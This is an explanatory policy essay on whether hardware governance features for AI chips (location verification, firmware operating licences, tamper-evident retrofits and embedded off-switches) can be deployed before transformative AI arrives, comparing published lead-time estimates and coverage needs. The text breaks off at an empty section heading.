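# Whether AI Chip Governance Features Can Arrive in Time if Transformative AI Comes Soon

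## What AI chip governance features are and what "in time" means

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Nvidia leads the market for them, and the most powerful sit in data centres. An AI chip governance feature, which researchers also call a hardware-enabled mechanism, lets an outside party verify or limit how people use a chip. Depending on the policy, that party could be the manufacturer, a regulator or, under a treaty, a foreign government. The feature can be in the chip itself, in its firmware (the low-level code that starts the chip and controls its basic functions) or in attached hardware.

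Some features only report information about a chip. Location verification, for example, checks where a chip is by timing its replies to servers at known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Other features can restrict a chip's use. An operating licence is a renewable cryptographic permission, and the chip stops working or slows down when it expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a licence could work. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, so it can reject forgeries. Each licence also carries a number that rises with every new issue, so that the chip can reject old licences, and the identity number of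 a single chip, so that a buyer cannot use one licence on many chips.

Most of these features resemble ones already in use. An iPhone blocks apps that Apple has not authorised, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Both examples come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The report made an early and influential case for governing AI through its hardware.

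### Why chips are the target

Training data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy, but chips are physical objects that can't be copied this way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or code: large training runs use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and the number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the model can do.

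Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, also needs many chips. O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as typical for a frontier developer in 2025. Very few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that TSMC depends on. A few allied governments could therefore agree on what every cutting-edge AI chip must contain. The burden on everyone else would be small, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

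Such features could provide checks that existing rules lack. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but regulators rely on the developers' own counts. Ansari finds no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Export controls similarly forbid chips from going to certain buyers but include no way to find out where a chip went after the sale.

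A few suppliers may not dominate the AI chip industry for long. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own chip projects, and Ansari warns that researching and rolling out a governance feature would take about as long as the period in which a few suppliers could all build it in. So there is a deadline even if transformative AI comes late.

### Three routes onto a chip

A firmware measure adds a feature to existing chips through an update that the manufacturer writes and signs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a simple example, firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep the chip working. A chip with Secure Boot, a check at start-up, runs only code with a valid signature. If it also has rollback protection, it rejects versions older than the one installed, so the owner cannot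 return to firmware that needed no authorisation. The measure uses circuits already on the chip, so it shares their weaknesses. An attacker with physical access can swap the firmware and disturb the supply voltage at the instant of the signature check, and the check may wrongly pass if the chip has no protection against this.

A retrofit is hardware added to a chip's board or server after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a separate processor in a spare expansion slot; each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 server rack has eight slots for drives, and operators may not fill them all. The added processor could read the AI chip's memory and check what it is computing. Another option is to replace the network card with one that has built-in monitoring. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme that needs no newly designed chips and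 could, in principle, be assembled from off-the-shelf parts. The scheme depends on guards, access controls and inspections at the site to keep the devices correctly wired. An owner can also detach an added device more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so Petrie and Aarne pair theirs with a sealed enclosure.

An integrated feature is part of the design of the chip or its board, so only newly made hardware can have it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each of which separately checks for an up-to-date authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat many of these blocks, whereas a firmware off-switch can have a single point of failure. Ansari, who credits the design to Petrie, reports that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion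 on an H100.

Integration is slow because the manufacturer has to cooperate, each type of chip needs its own redesign, and chips already in data centres don't benefit. Errors are also expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that if the security features in a generation of chips turn out to be flawed, fixing the problem could mean replacing millions of them.

Petrie and Aarne also discuss ordinary software on the processors that manage the AI chips. Outsiders can write it without a chip designer's help, and for much the same reason an owner can change it more easily than signed firmware. Among all the options, the quicker ones depend more on the security the chips already have.

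### How much tampering a feature must withstand

Chip security normally protects the user from thieves and hackers. A governance feature has to hold against the user, who owns the chip, has it on a bench and may have a laboratory. How well it must hold depends on who that user is, and CNAS distinguished three settings. (An "adversary" here is anyone trying to get round the feature, so a company dodging a regulation counts as one.)

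- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A cloud company with a reputation to lose in an allied country would fit.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums, but they still want nobody to find out. One might think of a smuggling network, or a government that is secretly cheating on a treaty it has signed.
- In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who knows. A state that has walked out of the treaty and kept the chips is in this position.

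A feature needs stronger protection against more determined attackers. Modest protection may be enough against someone who will hardly try. Against a covert attacker, a feature should be tamper-evident, which means that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. It need not stop the attack, because the risk of discovery deters the attacker, but someone has to inspect the chip. Evidence does not deter an open attacker, so the feature must be tamper-proof, which means it can withstand interference, or disable the chip when it occurs, even against a state with physical possession. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to disable a chip, including deleting the key it needs to start, blowing internal fuses and setting off a thin reactive layer that destroys the silicon. They also note that designers have tested few such protections on high-performance AI chips, which draw hundreds of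 watts and need far more cooling than the smart cards in much of the earlier research.

CNAS suggested a staged rollout, in which each step is of some use before the next is ready. Exported chips would first receive early operating licences through firmware updates, tied to the terms of the export licence, as an extra precaution where diversion is likely. Tamper-evident devices would follow, for sites that inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, making inspections less important. Meanwhile, officials could approve exports to riskier destinations as the hardware improved, and pay outsiders to find its flaws.

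Researchers disagree about whether governance needs the last stage at all, and much of the argument about timing depends on the answer. Ansari holds that tamper-evidence is the right standard and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne think the standard should depend on the purpose. They consider tamper-evidence sufficient for verifying what an owner has done with a chip, but not for enforcing a promise about what the owner will do next, because an owner who stops caring about discovery could remove the feature and keep computing. To enforce such a promise, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before the owner can remove the feature. The features needed for a policy that can rely on inspections are therefore much closer than those needed to bind a hostile state.

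### What "in time" means

Transformative AI is AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition is too vague for forecasting, so forecasters use narrower milestones, such as AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers. Two forecasts with the same date may therefore be about different events. A timeline is a person's belief about when transformative AI will arrive, stated as a date or a probability distribution.

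On the hardware side, a feature's lead time is the time from the start of serious work on it until it covers enough chips to matter. This includes research, design and manufacture, plus the time it takes for enough new chips to come into use alongside the old ones. The installed base is all the AI chips in use at a given time, measured by computing power because one new chip may do the work of several older ones. Coverage is the share of the installed base that has a working governance feature.

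The longer firms keep adding chips without a governance feature, the more new chips with it they will need to reach a given level of coverage. Suppose a hypothetical installed base has 100 units of computing power, none of it with the feature. If firms then add 100 units of new chips that all have it, coverage reaches 50%. If they add those 100 units without the feature and start including it a year later, they need 200 more units to reach the same 50%. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about the real market, where growing demand for chips without such features enlarges the pool that is harder to govern. Old chips also stay in use after new rules begin. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects them to leave a significant part of the world's computing power outside any hardware regime for a substantial period, though their share falls as newer chips spread.

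How many chips need a governance feature depends on what the feature is for. A scheme against smuggling needs it on chips that go to risky destinations. A treaty that forbids certain training runs needs it on nearly every large cluster, because a single cluster without it could be used for a forbidden run.

People who ask whether a feature will arrive "in time" may be asking whether a version will exist that works against the attackers it will face, whether it will cover enough chips, or whether an authority will be able to use it. To use it, an authority needs a legal right to demand the readings or withhold the licence, control of the cryptographic keys, and staff who can act on what they learn. Engineers can build a working version more or less alone, but coverage depends on factories and buyers, and an authority's ability to use the feature depends mostly on legislatures.

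Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has met the test of existence but, so far, neither of the other two. This free software, introduced in 2025, can verify the location and identity of customers' chips for US export compliance. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it monitored more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the end of November 2026, a number that a single frontier developer could already have had in 2025. Nvidia has now said that it will require neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool if they are outside the United States, but this is a seller's condition rather than a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Act was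 still before Congress in early December.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an integrated feature has a lead time of 3.7 to 7.9 years, while some forecasters expect transformative AI between 2027 and 2030. If both are right, a feature that chip designers begin work on now would not dominate frontier computing until the very end of that window or later. The question is whether firmware, retrofits or partial coverage can do enough before then, or whether the features will arrive only after the decisions they could have informed have been made.

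## The case that new governance chips will come too late

The argument that governance features will arrive too late has five premises:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive around 2027 to 2030.
2. Effective governance features need new chips.
3. New chips take roughly four to eight years to displace old ones, counting from the start of design work.
4. A feature is of little use until most computing power carries it.
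5. The outcomes that matter are settled by the time transformative AI arrives.

If chip designers start work in January 2027, premises 2 and 3 imply that chips with effective features will displace the old ones between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The features will do little good until then (premise 4). Transformative AI will probably have arrived by that time (premise 1), leaving little for the features to influence (premise 5).

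The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, even the latest of these dates leaves five years to spare. If a firmware update is good enough, existing chips could, on the most optimistic view, have the feature within months. If new chips displaced old ones in two years, they would dominate by the start of 2029, within the window in premise 1. If a feature is useful on the first chips that carry it, the benefits could begin in 2028, because the quickest redesign might take only a year. And if important decisions are still open after transformative AI arrives, a feature that becomes widespread in 2033 can still affect them.

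The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, though. For example, someone who expects very fast AI progress has reason to accept both premise 1 and premise 5, which would raise the figure. Even if the argument is flawed, the features could still fail to arrive in time because no government ever requires them.

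The premises also have to refer to the same event and the same policy. If a forecaster's milestone arrives in 2029 but the important decisions stay open until 2033, premise 1 is true of one event and premise 5 of another, and the argument fails. The meaning of "effective" can also shift between premises, because features for different policies have different lead times and need different coverage, so anyone who uses the argument has to make it separately for each policy.

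### Why existing chips may not be enough

Today's AI chips already contain much of what a governance feature needs. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacturing, and the chip checks its firmware at start-up and counts the operations it performs. With some added logic, a licence could cap those counts. But Ansari considers the existing counters a weak basis for governance against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

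Nvidia's Confidential Computing, a mode that shields a customer's code and data from whoever runs the server, has a similar gap. As Petrie and Aarne pointed out in April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that the mode could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Confidential Computing can also help an owner prove what a chip did, but it cannot stop the owner from running different software and using the chip for something else.

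These weaknesses lead designers towards new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* followed a proposal for a firmware off-switch, which would have been the fastest kind to deploy but less secure. Even new chips may not be enough without further research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

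All this supports premise 2 when the chips' owner is a state willing to attack them, but much less so when the owner is a cloud company under domestic law. Petrie and Aarne think verification software backed by existing chip security may be enough for cloud companies, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break it.

### Treaties need the least mature features

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use, including some, such as inspections, that are not chip features at all. The scale has four levels:

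- "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist.
- "Near-term" means that engineers have work to do but need no fundamental research.
- "Requires R&D" means that the idea is technically plausible but nobody has built a working prototype.
- "Speculative" means that there is a concept without a clear way to implement it.

Ansari then judged how well each mechanism suits different kinds of governance, from one country's regulations to a multilateral treaty with its own verification body. The table shows the ratings for the six mechanisms that form the core of treaty verification, and for a seventh that would be useful mainly for treaties.

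| Mechanism | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its operations in a way the owner cannot falsify | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | A developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and a verifier reruns short stretches to see whether they match | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure checks what the AI chip does | Requires R&D |
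| Hardware off-switch | The chip stops working without a current authorisation | Requires R&D |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and storage sites | Currently deployable |
| Supply chain controls | Governments restrict chipmaking equipment and monitor factories | Currently deployable in part, otherwise near-term |
| Multiparty control | A large training run starts only when several governments have signed for it | Speculative |

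Only two of the six core mechanisms, inspection and supply chain controls, are ready or nearly ready, and neither requires changing the chip. The other four work through the chip or hardware attached to it, and all require R&D.

Domestic regulators are better placed because they have legal power over the companies involved, so they can rely on cloud companies' billing records and on identity checks for large customers. Ansari rates a software version of location verification as near-term, but a hardware version with strong tamper resistance requires R&D.

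The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Chip firms or intelligence agencies may have made unpublished progress. But cautious scoring can't explain a gap as large as the one between inspections, which arms control bodies already carry out, and a tamper-resistant meter, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

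The chip designs may also be less finished than they look on paper. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated the full form of either the embedded off-switch or the guarantee processor, or tested them against physical attack. Ansari also doubts that the off-switch's security blocks can stay as small as planned. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring a circuit's power use, and makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting against this takes extra circuitry and design effort. Ansari advises lawmakers to fund the research first, because a law requiring features nobody can yet build is unenforceable.

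### How long new chips take to displace old ones

The range in premise 3 comes from a sum in Petrie and Aarne. They first allow one to four years for designers to add a feature to all the leading AI chips. They call this a rough estimate, and they had little evidence to base it on. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, though some sources say a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to rollout.

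Petrie and Aarne then add the time new chips need to displace old ones. For this they use figures on Nvidia's installed computing power from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. After a new generation of chips launches, they estimate, the old generation remains useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The totals are:

- fastest case: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years
- slowest case: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

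If work starts in January 2027, chips with the feature would displace older chips by September 2030 in the fastest case and November 2034 in the slowest. The first of these chips would ship at the start of 2028 in the fastest case and at the end of 2030 in the slowest. If the redesign takes three years, displacement would come 5.7 to 6.9 years after work starts, between September 2032 and November 2033.

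So even the fastest case comes near the end of the window in premise 1. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, chips with an integrated feature that designers begin now cannot displace older chips in time. If it arrives at the end of 2030, they could do so just in time if nearly everything goes well.

In this estimate, old chips are "displaced" once they are no longer useful for frontier development. Their owners may still use them to run finished models or train smaller ones, so displacement doesn't mean that every chip has the feature. The estimate assumes that computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. Petrie and Aarne are unsure that this can continue past 2030, when AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. If growth slowed, new chips would take longer to outweigh the old ones.

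More important, the count begins when manufacturers start active work, so it leaves out the time needed to persuade them or to pass a law that compels them. Each year of delay makes both dates a year later. Had firms started in January 2024, when CNAS published its report, the same range would run from September 2027 to November 2031, and much of it would fall inside the window in premise 1. CNAS expected development and deployment to take years in the most likely case, and warned that the need for effective controls could become acute in several years if AI kept advancing at the pace of 2022 and 2023.

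Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, a deadline that integrated features were always likely to miss. They chose it because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still be using that hardware if transformative AI came several years later. But their paper appeared in April 2025, so three years of redesign would have brought the first chips to market in spring 2028, and those chips would still have had to replace older ones. This helps explain why the paper concentrates on options that firms could deploy relatively quickly.

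### Other estimates of the lead time

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to develop adequate hardware security, not counting deployment. Ansari uses the same range and adds four years for sufficiently widespread deployment, a figure also credited to CNAS. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari gives as "6 to 8+".

Estimates for the strongest features are longer. Some forecasts start from a figure of four to eight years for full tamper-proofing, also attributed to CNAS. That range appears to be for the ideal solution, a chip that can resist an openly hostile state without inspections. The estimate of 18 months to four years seems to be for a lower standard, adequate security, which may mean only tamper-evidence where inspectors can visit.

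Progress since 2024 might take a year off the longer range, leaving three to seven years. Replacing the chips in major data centres could then take another three to five years, for a total of six to twelve. Counted from the start of 2026, that puts wide deployment of the strongest features between the start of 2032 and the end of 2037.

The next table gives each estimate the same starting date, January 2027.

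| Estimate | What it includes | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Development of adequate hardware security | 1.5 to 4 | Mid-2028 to end of 2030, before deployment |
| Petrie and Aarne | Redesign of all leading chips, then displacement in frontier development | 3.7 to 7.9 | September 2030 to November 2034 |
| Ansari | Development, then widespread deployment | 6 to 8 or more | Start of 2033 to end of 2034 or later |
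| Strongest tamper-proofing | Development, then replacement in major data centres | 6 to 12 | Start of 2033 to end of 2038 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Ansari's numbers and those for the strongest tamper-proofing both come from CNAS, and Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS report, also co-wrote the paper with Petrie. The estimate of displacement time is the firmest because it uses data on earlier generations of Nvidia chips. The time for development and redesign is an educated guess, mostly by people outside the chip firms.

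It is also unclear how much security research and chip design can overlap. If firms must first spend four years developing an enclosure that works with an AI chip's heat and power demands, then four years redesigning their products around it, the total with displacement comes to almost twelve years. Firms could build on existing work, though. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, that hold the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device was broken. However, these devices protect small cryptographic processors, and it is uncertain how well they would resist an attack by a state.

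A long lead time is a problem even if premise 1 is false. Ansari estimates that a few firms will dominate chipmaking until around 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. By then other countries may have advanced factories of their own, and developers may be able to train large models on chips in scattered locations. If a feature is not ready until 2035, it may come too late for any small group of governments to require it.

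### How much coverage is enough

Premise 4 rests on the worry that a rule-breaker can move a forbidden job to chips without the feature. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and a treaty forbids training runs that need 10. If 80 units carry the feature, the other 20 are enough for two forbidden runs. Coverage has to exceed 90% before the remaining chips are too few for even one, so "most computing power" is too low a threshold for a treaty like this.

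If better algorithms cut the forbidden run from 10 units to 5, the required coverage rises further, to more than 95%. The run may also not need all its chips in one place. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but if they can, a government could not rule out a forbidden run just by checking the largest data centres.

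Premise 4 is much less plausible for export controls, which need the feature only on chips bound for risky destinations. Partial coverage may also be useful for other policies, depending on which chips have the feature.

### When the outcomes are settled

The case for premise 5 begins with the purpose of the features, which in many proposals is to limit the size of training runs or to let rival states check that each is keeping a promise to hold back. Those decisions come before the most capable systems exist, and a limit on training does not remove a system that a developer has already trained.

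CNAS proposed putting the features on chips before anyone decides how to use them, which partly solves the timing problem. Governments could then respond to a new threat with dormant features already on the chips, without waiting years for new hardware. This saves time only if the chips are in place before the threat appears, so it is mainly a reason to start early.

Premise 5 is the hardest of the five to test, because it concerns a world with transformative AI, which nobody has seen. Companies need chips to run a model as well as to train it, so controlling chips could still have some value after transformative AI arrives. The premise is most plausible for rules about who may build such a system first, and less plausible for rules about how people use it afterwards.

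### A similar argument about where chips are made

A broader version of the "too late" argument is about the contest between the United States and China over who makes and owns AI chips. On this view, if transformative AI comes soon, the location of the chips is already decided, because new factories and power plants take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed more than four years to begin volume production. If transformative AI comes late, control of production is also thought to matter little, because chips will go wherever they are most profitable and the gains will go to whoever makes the best use of AI.

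The first half of this argument partly applies to governance features. Factories and features built into chips both take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will get neither in time. But TSMC can make a redesigned chip in its existing plants, so the pace depends on how long it takes to design the new chips and for them to displace older ones, rather than on construction.

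Some chip policies can also affect AI much sooner than a factory can. A ban on selling finished chips to a country can affect its AI models within one to two and a half years, because buyers would have needed six to twelve months to obtain and install the chips and another six to eighteen months to train models on them. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer, and new controls might not affect a country's AI models until about 2030. A location check that made the ban on finished chips easier to enforce could take effect as quickly as the ban itself.

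The second half carries over less well, because it is about economic advantage. Defenders of export controls dispute it even as an economic argument, since they think a lead in computing power is valuable in itself. A feature that verifies a treaty is meant to let rivals check each other's promises, wherever the chips are. Market pressure would still be a difficulty, since buyers who want to avoid oversight may pay extra for chips without the feature, giving smugglers or rival manufacturers a reason to supply them.

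The argument about production doesn't independently support premise 5 either. Dismissing a factory because it will open in 2031 already assumes that the contest will be over by then.

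## The reply that firmware can govern chips already in use

The quickest way to answer the "too late" argument is to reject premise 2, that effective governance features need new chips. Many AI chips already in data centres run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Many can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the chip's identity and firmware state. Some governance features may therefore need only a firmware update.

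Governing chips already in use through firmware could save years. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed an operating licence that a manufacturer could deliver as firmware, and roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, both new chips and chips already sold could have the feature within a year. If work began in January 2027, they could have it by January 2028, more than two and a half years before chips with an integrated feature could displace older ones even in the fastest case. Petrie made the estimate without the details of chip designs, which manufacturers do not publish. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also describes checks on exported chips that would be feasible in about a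 year.

Whether these measures are effective depends on what a government wants from them. Of these, researchers have worked out location verification and operating licences in the most detail.

### Checking where a chip is

The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
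2. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, the owner can't reuse an earlier reply. The signature prevents another machine near the landmark from answering for a chip elsewhere, as long as the key stays secret.

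Light in a vacuum travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for 150 kilometres of distance, and a 10-millisecond reply gives the limit of 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which cuts the limit to roughly 1,000 kilometres if the signal travelled only by fibre. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because radio links carry signals at almost the vacuum speed.

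Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a regulator wants to be sure they are not in China. A landmark in Singapore is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur and just under 2,000 from the island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan. An honest owner should be able to reply in that time, since the round trip by fibre takes about 3 milliseconds plus delays along the way. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the landmark, including Hainan and Hong Kong. It may still be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection, but the test can't confirm that.

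An owner can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near a permitted place but poor at proving that it is in a forbidden one. For this reason, CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let owners prove their chips were not in China, which puts the burden of proof on the owner.

Location is harder to verify near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it, to show that the chip is outside China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) found the method less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls.

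The news site Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, reports a demonstration on H100s. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that an update could be enough because the chips already have the hardware to communicate and would only need new firmware from Nvidia to exchange signals with the landmarks.

### How CSET compared the options

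In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, published a study of these methods, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or timed signals.

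The authors judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an October 2026 interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained to Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The authors simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find relative to its cost. Physical inspections did not beat timed signals in any scenario. Timed signals also scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024, IAPS had estimated that a software-only version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, but CSET has a more elaborate system in mind.

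The details of that system appear in a critical commentary, R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from a Washington think tank. It cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmark servers and describes three places where the chip's reply could be signed:

- Signing in ordinary software is cheapest but least secure.
- Signing in dedicated hardware is most secure, but chips already sold don't have that hardware.
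- Signing in firmware is a compromise, and CSET recommends it.

CSET would use timed signals to find suspicious chips and then send inspectors to investigate. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be smuggled at each sale. CSET therefore wants one body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after it is resold. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

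At first, companies could choose any method that met the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require the one that worked best or keep the choice open. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but even if the firmware took only a year, a uniform system would take longer.

According to CSET, location verification would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading it, but nobody can know in advance how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also thinks the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. The firmware approach relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that holds the keys for attestation, and some chips under export control don't have one. Chips can also lose their connection for innocent reasons, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling. IAPS adds that timed signals reveal little while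 chips are in transit or storage, when many diversions could happen.

R Street objects that the system could make the chips less secure. Opening a communication path to the protected area would give hackers a new way in, and the landmarks would be a target for attacks that overload them with traffic. Smugglers could also put chips in places where the estimates are ambiguous. The danger to the protected area deserves the most weight, since customers rely on that area to keep their data private. Overloading the landmarks would interrupt the checks but would not by itself expose what the chips are doing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says in *The Chip Security Act* that timed signals cannot read a chip's workload. That is true, but the firmware that handles the signals could still contain a mistake.

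### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already provides part of such a system. A data-centre operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia. Nvidia says the program is read-only, so it can't change a server's settings or enforce a licence.

Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also checks that each chip is genuine and unaltered. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values. This works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Location checks have worked on H100s in a demonstration, so the limit seems to come from Nvidia's software rather than the chips.

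Nvidia's launch post describes sorting chips into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location at which the customer enrolled them. This helps customers manage their equipment, but it is weak evidence of where a chip is if the customer lies. TechInformed, citing a Reuters report, describes a stronger check, an optional Nvidia feature that estimates a chip's country from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia has also told Congressman Bill Foster privately that it can locate its chips, according to Vlachakis (2026) of the Greek site Techblog.

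Nvidia introduced the software as "opt-in" and "optional". As Tom's Hardware pointed out, this may limit its use against smugglers, who have good reason not to install it. Nvidia's new condition for neoclouds outside the United States partly addresses this problem. If one of these companies secretly resells its chips, the chips may stop reporting, and Nvidia can ask why. But Nvidia decides which customers the condition covers and what happens to those that break it.

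### How a firmware licence would work

A location check doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working. An operating licence is more powerful, because the chip stops working if nobody renews the licence. Petrie calls the design "offline licensing", since the chip doesn't need an internet connection to check a licence.

To obtain a licence, the owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, which it could do through a web portal or even by email. The regulator can also ask who will use the chips, where and for what. If it approves, it creates a small signed file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, the licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The manufacturer can deliver the files through its existing servers, but Petrie would not let it decide who gets them, because refusing customers could harm its reputation.

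Petrie counts clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use and because every AI chip can count them. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and then looks for a licence in its memory. It checks the signature and both numbers, and rejects an unreasonable allowance, such as a negative one.

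The regulator's public key is part of the firmware. If the owner replaces the key, the firmware no longer matches the manufacturer's signature and the chip won't start. If the chip finds a valid licence, it records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter. Otherwise, it displays an error and does no computing.

The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. A licence therefore expires after a certain amount of use rather than on a particular date, although the chip loses any unused allowance when its owner switches it off. Renewal repeats the process. Owners can store several licences in advance so that their work isn't interrupted.

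Stored licences slow an emergency stop. If a regulator discovers a dangerous model and stops issuing licences, an owner with ten weeks' worth can carry on for ten weeks. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

Memory is another constraint. The safest place to record used licences is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, uses one for each licence and stays in service for five years, each licence has to last about 18 days on average. The regulator therefore can't stop chips much faster than that. Chips without suitable memory could request a new authorisation every time they start, but this makes the system more complicated.

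Manufacturers could install the firmware on new chips in the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring owners by law to update or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. The update also has to set the chip's rollback protection to reject older firmware, and the chip should report that this has happened.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes similar firmware, which could deactivate a chip that enters an unauthorised area. It treats the measure as an imperfect addition to export controls, one that would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Even so, licences face more resistance than location checks. Nvidia publicly opposes "kill switches", and the CAIS Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act would mandate location checks but not kill switches.

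### Chips that escape the update or break it

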